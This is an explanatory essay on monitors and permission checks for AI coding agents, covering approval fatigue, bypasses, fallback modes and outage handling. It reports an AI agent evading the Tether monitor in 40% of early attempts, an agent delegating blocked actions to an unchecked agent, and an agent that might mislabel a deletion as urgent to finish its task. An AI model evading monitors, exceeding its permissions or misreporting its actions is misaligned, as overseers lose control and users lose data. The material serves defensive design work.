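Suppose a monitor stops 80% of the harmful actions it reviews, and people switch it off in 5% of sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in every session, the monitor stops 76% of them overall (0.80 × 0.95). The developer then makes it stricter, and it stops 95% of the harmful actions it reviews, but the extra false blocks lead people to switch it off in 25% of sessions. It now stops about 71% overall (0.95 × 0.75). The stricter version is an improvement only if people leave it on in more than 80% of sessions.

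Most of the evidence on how people respond to frequent blocks comes from approval prompts, which hold an action until the user answers. Prompts interrupt people much more often than a monitor does. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. People probably react less strongly to a monitor that blocks one action in a few hundred than to these prompts.

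### Approvals, exceptions and bypasses

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference between their responses to prompts and plans as a sign that many people approve commands without reviewing them.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. If one prompt in 100 shows an unwanted action, a user who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will still approve 99%. Plans also differ from commands, since a user may reject a plan because it is incomplete or they have changed their mind.

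Users' settings are stronger evidence, because a standing exception applies to commands that nobody has seen yet. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python script can also do things like delete a folder. Auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

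Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Some of those sessions may run in isolated containers, where bypassing the checks is more reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't count them separately.

OpenAI found similar habits among Codex users. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a "sizable minority" in the company's internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its checks off, so the first agent could delegate anything it wasn't allowed to do itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, explains that "always allow" buttons generally reduce fatigue but silently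 expand what the system allows.

Developers report reading permission requests with varying care. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In overlapping answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Still, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people who skim may not skim every request.

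Careless approval also turns up in accident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let all actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Like the news reports of lost data, this collection can't show how often such approvals go wrong.

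### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Anthropic measured attention more directly in the study that produced auto mode's 11% miss rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

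The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's counts imply the following overlap:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If a tester had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the total number of catches would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that the monitor misses may also be harder for people to catch, much as two similar monitors can miss the same commands.

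Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

If those rates held in practice, asking users less often could stop more harm. Suppose a rule sends all 100 actions in a session to the user, who catches 17% of the harmful ones in the first half and 5% in the second. If harmful actions are spread evenly, the user catches about 11% of them. If the rule instead sends only the ten riskiest actions, and these include 90% of the harmful ones, the user catches 17% of those, or about 15% of all harmful actions.

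However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so part of the decline may reflect which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

The test environment may also have made people careless. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer who might lose a week's work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands either the testers or auto mode stopped in this study. That omission matters because a reviewer who rejected every prompt would catch all the dangerous commands but also block all the harmless ones.

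Even so, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode. None of these limits seems likely to explain so large a difference when the commands are this obvious. The result is weaker evidence about subtle cases, where the danger depends on what the user wanted.

People did much better in an experiment with short sessions and plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. This result isn't directly comparable with the 13.6% because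 the actions were too different from dangerous shell commands, but it suggests that people can pay attention when there are few prompts and each one is easy to understand.

Seeing fewer prompts did not necessarily make people more careful, though. Yan asked another group to set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about each action separately. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

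The participants who set rules saw prompts determined by those rules, and Yan recruited some of them later than the other groups, so the groups' approval rates are not directly comparable. Perhaps people who had just set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. A designer who cuts the number of prompts should still measure whether people read the remaining ones.

### Harm in flagged sessions

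Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

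Those are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then have a slightly worse record. Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flags each kind of session, so this remains possible.

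Some users choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when changing production systems. If many engineers do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for severe harm than auto mode sessions, however carefully people review each action. Despite its artificial setting, the experiment with paid testers is better evidence because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

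### Silenced alarms on Deepwater Horizon

Frequent false alarms have had similar effects in older industries. In April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, a technician on the rig, testified that the general alarm was "inhibited" because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning (Claims Journal, 2010).

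The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion* (2011) gives a slightly different account, in which the crew routinely set certain gas detectors to "inhibited". These detectors still reported gas to a control panel, but no alarm sounded. The general alarm was a separate system that the crew had to set off by hand, and they failed to do so after two gas detectors activated.

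The crew had also bypassed a device that protected the control panel for the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well. Air pressure kept flammable gas out of the panel, and the device cut the power if that pressure fell. Opening the panel's doors could trip it, so the crew left it bypassed to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. The chief electrician testified that a crew member had told him the device had "been in bypass for five years".

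The U.S. Coast Guard did not establish that either change caused the explosion and could not determine exactly where the gas ignited. Several gas alarms reached the bridge that night, but the crew there had no training or procedures for deciding when to shut down the engines. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence that people disable alarms that disturb them than that these particular alarms would have saved the rig.

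### Suppressed braking in Uber's test car

Uber's engineers built a similar exemption into their software. In March 2018, one of the company's automated test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a feature called action suppression, which held back the brakes for one second when the car detected an emergency that required hard braking. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

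The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay lasted one second. By then the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, so, as designed, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

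Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's, not because of false alarms. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

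The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's distraction by her phone, on which she was streaming a video. It accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable when a system still in development produces false alarms. But Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the missing braking and did little to make sure she was paying attention. It had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from inside the cars.

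A developer takes a similar risk by letting an agent's action run after a timeout on the assumption that the user is watching. After the crash, Uber phased out action suppression, put a second operator back in each car and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

### When is loosening a rule justified?

If a monitor's rule blocks thousands of harmless actions and hardly any harmful ones, loosening it can improve safety, because people then have less reason to switch the monitor off. Before loosening the rule, the developer should check a sample of what it blocked and specify which dangerous versions of those actions will stay blocked. Loosening counts as drift if people remove a protection only because it annoys them, or if a temporary exemption becomes permanent because nobody goes back to it.

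Anthropic has loosened auto mode's rules for pushing code (uploading changes to a shared repository) in stages. In March 2026, the defaults allowed pushes to the session's working branch, a separate line of changes, and blocked pushes straight to the main branch because they bypass review. A later version also allowed pushes to branches Claude had created and routine pushes to the default branch, which is usually the main one. Since version 2.1.211, auto mode has allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository.

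According to Anthropic, auto mode still blocks pushes that overwrite history or include a secret. It also separately evaluates pushes to non-default branches whose names suggest publication, such as "production" or "release".

The change looks reasonable for many projects, because an ordinary push leaves earlier versions in the history and people can usually reverse it. It is riskier for a company that publishes its website automatically from the default branch, because a bad push could reach customers within minutes. Anthropic's documentation doesn't give the number of false blocks under the old rule or of harmful pushes under the new one, so outsiders can't check whether the change was worthwhile. A company that prefers more caution can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every push.

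Other rules have become stricter. Since version 2.1.257, the monitor has blocked requests for the host machine's credentials until the settings name the identity that the task uses. Anthropic also stopped the monitor from reading exceptions in a settings file inside the project folder, where a hostile repository could plant them. Any change to the rules, stricter or looser, makes older measurements less reliable. For example, the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used version 2.1.205, which came before the wider rule on pushes.

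### Controls on exceptions

An exception should cover only what the work needs. Anthropic recommends different fixes for different false blocks. If the agent needs a destination throughout a task, such as a company's package server, the user can add it to a list of trusted places. If the user wants a particular command to run without review from now on, they can write a rule for it. For a single action, they can state what they want and let the agent try again. For example, someone who wants to delete "old-exports" can say so without writing a rule that allows deletions in general.

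In auto mode, an exception that one developer adds can override some of the block rules that a company has set for everyone. The company should therefore use centrally managed deny rules for actions that must never run. These rules apply before an action reaches the monitor, and developers can't override them. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, use deny rules to ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it.

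Adding a stricter rule can weaken a monitor if someone enters it wrongly. Auto mode's settings use the marker "$defaults" to keep the built-in rules alongside the user's own. If a user adds a ban to the list of ordinary block rules but leaves out the marker, the user's list replaces the built-in one, which removes the bans on production deployments and on overwriting shared history. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in force, which is worth running after every change.

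An exception should also have an expiry date and a named owner. Otherwise, one made for a two-week database migration could still be in place five years later. When the date arrives, the owner has to renew the exception with a reason or let it lapse. Auto mode's exceptions are plain sentences, so a company would have to keep the dates and names in a separate register and remove expired exceptions itself.

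Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A user who approves the same kind of command 20 times may trust it, or may have stopped reading the prompts after the third. A permanent exception based on those approvals could keep allowing commands that the user approved only out of fatigue. The software could instead propose a narrow rule with an expiry date and show a few of the commands it would allow.

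Regular reviews of denied actions help a company find false blocks before people switch the monitor off. Claude Code keeps a list of recent denials, and Anthropic says repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the monitor lacks context. Suppose a team reviews 50 denials and finds that 40 involve one internal server. Trusting that server would remove most interruptions. Allowing all network requests would also remove protection against leaks. The reviewer needs the original shell command to judge this, because the list shows only the agent's description of it.

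An exception that is too broad won't show up in a log of denials, because the harmful actions it lets through are never denied. The owner should therefore also inspect a random sample of the actions that each exception allowed. A rule that allows "python" might look harmless in the settings file, but a sample of 30 commands could include several that delete files or send data elsewhere.

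## What can a monitor do besides allow or block?

Users would have less reason to switch a monitor off if a doubtful action didn't always end in a block. The software can instead put the agent into a degraded mode, where it continues some of its work under tighter limits. For example, if the monitor times out while checking the deletion of "old-exports", the agent could still list the folder's contents, look for a backup and draft a question for the owner. Engineers design similar modes for cars and aircraft, partly because those machines can't always stop.

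### Minimal risk conditions

In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The term basically covers where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). Under proposed guidance for United Nations vehicle rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but how it gets there can vary.

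*Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault may pull onto a motorway's hard shoulder and stop gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor that detects obstacles ahead, may stop at once. It can no longer reliably detect what is in its path, so even a short drive to the kerb could be riskier than blocking the lane.

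### Handing control to something simpler

In the Simplex architecture, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over when a complex, unverified one might cause harm. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the switching logic. They call a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system safe from then on. The switch works like this:

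1. The complex controller normally runs the system.
2. At regular intervals, a decision module calculates whether the worst possible action could make the state unrecoverable before the next check.
3. If it could, the simple controller takes over.
4. The complex controller gets control back only when the system has a larger safety margin than the one that triggered the switch.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking, the car's safety margin is

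h = d − v²/2a.

Let λ be the most that h could shrink before the next check. The simple controller brakes when h < λ and returns control when h > mλ, where m > 1.

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it can also accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared, and the module checks ten times a second, the margin can shrink by about 3 metres between checks, so the brakes come on when the wall is less than 43 metres away. That possible loss of margin, λ, shrinks as the car slows. With m at 5, the complex controller gets control back at just under 4 metres per second. With m at 1, it could get control back after a tenth of a second, and the two controllers would keep alternating.

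The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job as the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, where the complex controller proposes ambitious actions but may carry them out only while the safeguards permit it. For an AI agent, the simple controller could be a few tested scripts, such as one that reconnects a website to its old database. Deciding when to switch is difficult because no formula measures how close an agent is to an unrecoverable state, so a designer has to list the actions that would make recovery impossible, such as deleting the last backup.

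*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simple controller that can fly a fixed-wing aircraft in safe circles. It also describes Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that levels the wings and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground. In May 2016, Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn.

Auto GCAS fails open. It does nothing if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Failing open makes sense when a pilot is usually flying safely and the automatic manoeuvre could itself cause a crash.

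### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, drawing on an external investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, with the pedestrian underneath, it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

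According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision. It mistook this collision for a side impact and pulled over. Cruise's remedy was an update that would have kept the car stationary.

The crash is evidence against a badly chosen fallback, not against stopping. Staying still would have been much safer here, though in other cases Waymo's stalled cars held up an ambulance and firefighters. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman thinks a brief wait for their help would have been justified.

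The car's fallback relied on the same mistaken model of its surroundings that had made the fallback necessary. A much simpler check ended the dragging. The car detected a slipping wheel, entered a degraded mode and slowed to a stop without ever recognising the person underneath. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. An agent's fallback should likewise not rely on any fact the monitor couldn't establish. If nobody knows which database a command will reach, a clean-up script that uses the same connection is no safer.

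### An agent halted midway through a migration

In the earlier example of a database move, a block at the last step left the website with no database. A similar move of a shop's orders, with the monitor reviewing each step separately, has these possible stopping points:

| Step | Situation if the agent stops after this step |
|---|---|
| 1. Copy existing orders to the new database | The shop works; there is a spare copy |
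| 2. Stop the old database accepting orders | The shop can't take orders |
| 3. Copy orders that arrived since step 1 | The shop can't take orders |
| 4. Connect the website to the new database | The shop works; the old database is still there |
| 5. Delete the old database | The shop works; the old copy is gone |

The good stopping points are after steps 1 and 4, so before step 2 the monitor should review and approve the exact commands for steps 2 to 4 together. If the monitor is down at that point, the agent waits with the shop still open. If the monitor fails later, the agent can finish the approved steps. The approval should expire after, say, ten minutes, so that the agent can't use it the next day, when the facts may have changed.

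Step 3 may still fail for another reason, such as a full disk. The agent then needs a rollback, a procedure that undoes the completed steps. In this case, the rollback would reopen the old database for orders. People should approve and test it in advance, because otherwise a monitor that fails closed would block the rollback too. In the RESCUE robot tests, a prepared retreat also cost less than stopping and resetting the scene.

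Rollback stops being safe soon after step 4. Once customers have placed orders in the new database, going back to the old one would lose those orders unless someone copied them across. If a fault appears then, it is better to stay on the new database and postpone step 5. Some effects can't be rolled back at all, such as an email telling customers that their orders have shipped.

The agent also needs checkpoints, which are saved records of its completed steps and the data needed to restore them. A checkpoint can be wrong about the last step. Zheng and colleagues note that a reply can time out after the database has made the change, and an agent that repeats the step without checking might then charge a customer twice. For a schema migration, which changes a database's structure, they therefore require the change to be compatible, approved and not already in effect.

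Where possible, the agent should put related changes into one database transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. Some operations can leave partial results when interrupted. In *To create or not to create that index*, Johnston (2023) answers a user of the PostgreSQL database who had started building an index, a structure that speeds up searches, with a method that lets other work continue during the build. The user cancelled the build, which left an "invalid" index behind, and the next attempt failed because the name already existed. An agent that only retried would keep getting the same error, so its recovery script has to remove the invalid index first.

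### Read-only work and delay

Read-only work is the easiest degraded mode to offer during an outage. The agent needs an account that cannot write, because a command's name doesn't reliably show what it does. For example, a tool called "check-files" might also repair the files it checks. The agent should also lose general internet access, since even a request to fetch a web page can send out private data in the URL.

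Reading files can also lead a monitor to block an agent's later actions by mistake. Tether, the rule-based monitor from Sistla and colleagues, treats an agent as having seen every file its commands open. If the agent searches the whole disk for a word, it opens secret files, and Tether then blocks some of its later actions. This caused 17 of Tether's 74 false blocks. A read-only mode should therefore cover the folders the task needs and leave out places where the company keeps passwords.

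Delay suits actions that are just as useful an hour later. Each delayed action needs a deadline, a rule for what happens when the deadline passes, and a unique identifier so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore a duplicate payment. When the monitor comes back online, it should review the action using current facts. Delay fails if harm grows during the wait, as with a leaked password.

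### A trial run in a disposable copy

Tether lets a command run before deciding whether to keep its effects:

1. It places a temporary layer over the computer's files. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes goes into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file or contact another computer, for example.
3. It holds each outgoing network request and notes its destination and, where it can, its contents.
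4. It translates these records into simple actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against a written policy.
5. It releases a held request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. If the policy allows the whole run, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also tracks where data has been. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. A monitor that checked only the text of the command would have to treat both uploads the same way.

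The method needs a complete record of what the command did. Sistla and colleagues had an AI agent try to get past Tether on ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which had gaps such as failing to track hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of fixes, the agent no longer succeeded. The current version still can't follow background processes or database queries, and the recording slowed the experiments considerably. A trial run also can't take back a network request that Tether has already released, even if the command breaks a rule later.

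Trial runs can help when an AI monitor is down. Tether's checks use no AI model, so they would keep working if the company that hosts the monitor had an outage. An agent could also finish a trial run and hold the result until the monitor is back. Someone may have edited the real files in the meantime, so the software has to check for changes before applying the result.

### A condition checked at the moment of writing

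The condition guard described earlier has the database check a condition, such as "nothing refers to this file", as it makes the change. A colleague therefore can't alter the file's record between the check and the change, but the guard doesn't protect against dangers that its author left out of the condition.

Even the right condition can fail if it depends on information stored elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues tested three ways to delete a file that other records might refer to, running each one 100 times per situation. Checking only the file's own record allowed every unsafe deletion. Also checking for references stopped the deletion if a reference was already there, but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still saving one. The third method made both programs lock the file's record before proceeding, so one had to wait for the other. It prevented every unsafe deletion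 and raised the typical time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

The lock works only if every program that adds references uses it. A company can't enforce that when the relevant fact is in another company's system. In a related test, the database relied on a separate service for permissions. When the researchers withdrew permission between the check and the write, the change still went through. Such cases made up 9.1% of all decisions.

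A condition like this can replace the monitor only for narrow actions that someone has already authorised. The database can show that nothing refers to a file, but not whether the user wants to keep it.

### Asking a person, with the missing evidence stated

The usual approval prompt leaves out much of what a reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asking to send it to the auditor. The prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so the request looks fine.

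Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence stating the combined result, in this case that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The monitor writes these statements from its own records rather than the agent's account.

They tested the ledger with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

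| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The ledger's advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organising the facts may not have helped. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface.

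Half of the requests were harmful, far more than in ordinary use. At the earlier prices, replacing the short description with the ledger costs about 57 cents per question, 28 cents for reading time and 29 cents for extra rejections of harmless actions. If one action in 5,000 is harmful and each harmful action would cost $5,000, the ledger prevents only about 31 cents of harm per question. If each would cost $100,000, it prevents about $6. The ledger is therefore worth using for high-stakes actions, while the short description may be enough for the rest.

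Hossain and colleagues also suggest sending "unknown" verdicts to a person and stating what evidence is missing, though they didn't test this. For "old-exports", the message could read: "You asked the agent to lower the storage bill. It is trying to delete this folder, which contains invoices. The monitor could not check whether another copy exists, because the backup service did not respond. Do you know of one?" The owner can answer that question, but would be more likely to guess if the message only asked "Allow deletion?"

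A slower automated reviewer can handle some of these questions first. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a monitor that compares each action with patterns from earlier legitimate runs. If the result is ambiguous, the monitor checks whether sensitive values, such as an email address, are familiar and come from a trusted source. Only the remaining cases go to an AI model. On two benchmarks, the system blocked about 94% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. If the AI model went down, the two simpler checks could still decide the cases that don't normally reach it.

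### Ten actions during an outage

Suppose an agent is working on the company's storage bill when its monitor goes down, and nobody knows for how long. The right response to each proposed action depends on whether someone can reverse it, how many people or systems it reaches, and what happens if it waits:

| Proposed action | Reversible? | Reach | Urgent? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List folders and their sizes | Changes nothing | Agent only | No | Run from a read-only account |
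| 2. Draft a savings report | Yes | Agent's workspace | No | Run in the sandbox |
| 3. Run a script that compresses old logs | Unclear | Shared files | No | Trial run; hold the result for the monitor |
| 4. Delete a temporary file the agent made | No | One file | No | Run only if the file is unchanged and nothing refers to it |
| 5. Move "old-exports" to cheaper storage | Yes | Colleagues who use it | No | Delay and retry |
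| 6. Delete "old-exports" | Perhaps not | Whole company | No | Block until the monitor returns |
| 7. Email the report to an outside accountant | No | Outside the company | No | Save as a draft |
| 8. Cancel a storage plan that renews at midnight | No | Any program that uses it | Yes | Ask a person, stating what is unknown |
| 9. Revoke a storage password found on a public website | Yes, with a new password | Programs that use it | Yes | Run a pre-approved script and alert staff |
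| 10. Turn on the new backup job, with the old one already off | Yes | All company data | Yes | Roll back by turning the old job on |

Actions 5 and 6 differ only in how much harm a mistake would do. Moving the folder might break a colleague's program for an afternoon, whereas deleting it could destroy the only copy of the invoices. Neither is urgent, so the agent can postpone both during a short outage. If the outage lasts all day, a person could reasonably approve the move after a quick look, but should find a backup before approving the deletion.

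Action 8 needs a default in case the reviewer doesn't answer. If renewal costs $1,200 and nobody answers by midnight, the agent should let the plan renew. The company loses $1,200, which is probably less than it would lose by cutting off a program that still stores its data there. The question to the reviewer should include what the monitor couldn't determine: "The monitor could not establish whether anything still uses this plan."

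Action 9 goes ahead because the password is already public, and acting was the better choice under the threshold formula in that case. But an attacker who caused the outage might plant a false report of a leak to make the agent lock the company out. So the script should check that the published password is real, revoke only that one, and leave staff another way in.

Action 10 is half of a change the agent has already begun. Blocking it and doing nothing else would leave the company without backups, possibly overnight. Turning the old job back on restores an arrangement that worked yesterday, and the agent can try the switch again when the monitor is available.

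People should write these assignments before an outage, and the surrounding software should apply them. If the agent could classify its own actions, it might describe the deletion of "old-exports" as urgent and reversible in order to finish its task. The software can instead use facts that the agent doesn't control, such as which account a command uses, whether a tested backup exists and whether the recipient is outside the company. When it can't establish one of those facts, it should assume the less favourable answer, for example that there is no backup or that the recipient is outside the company.
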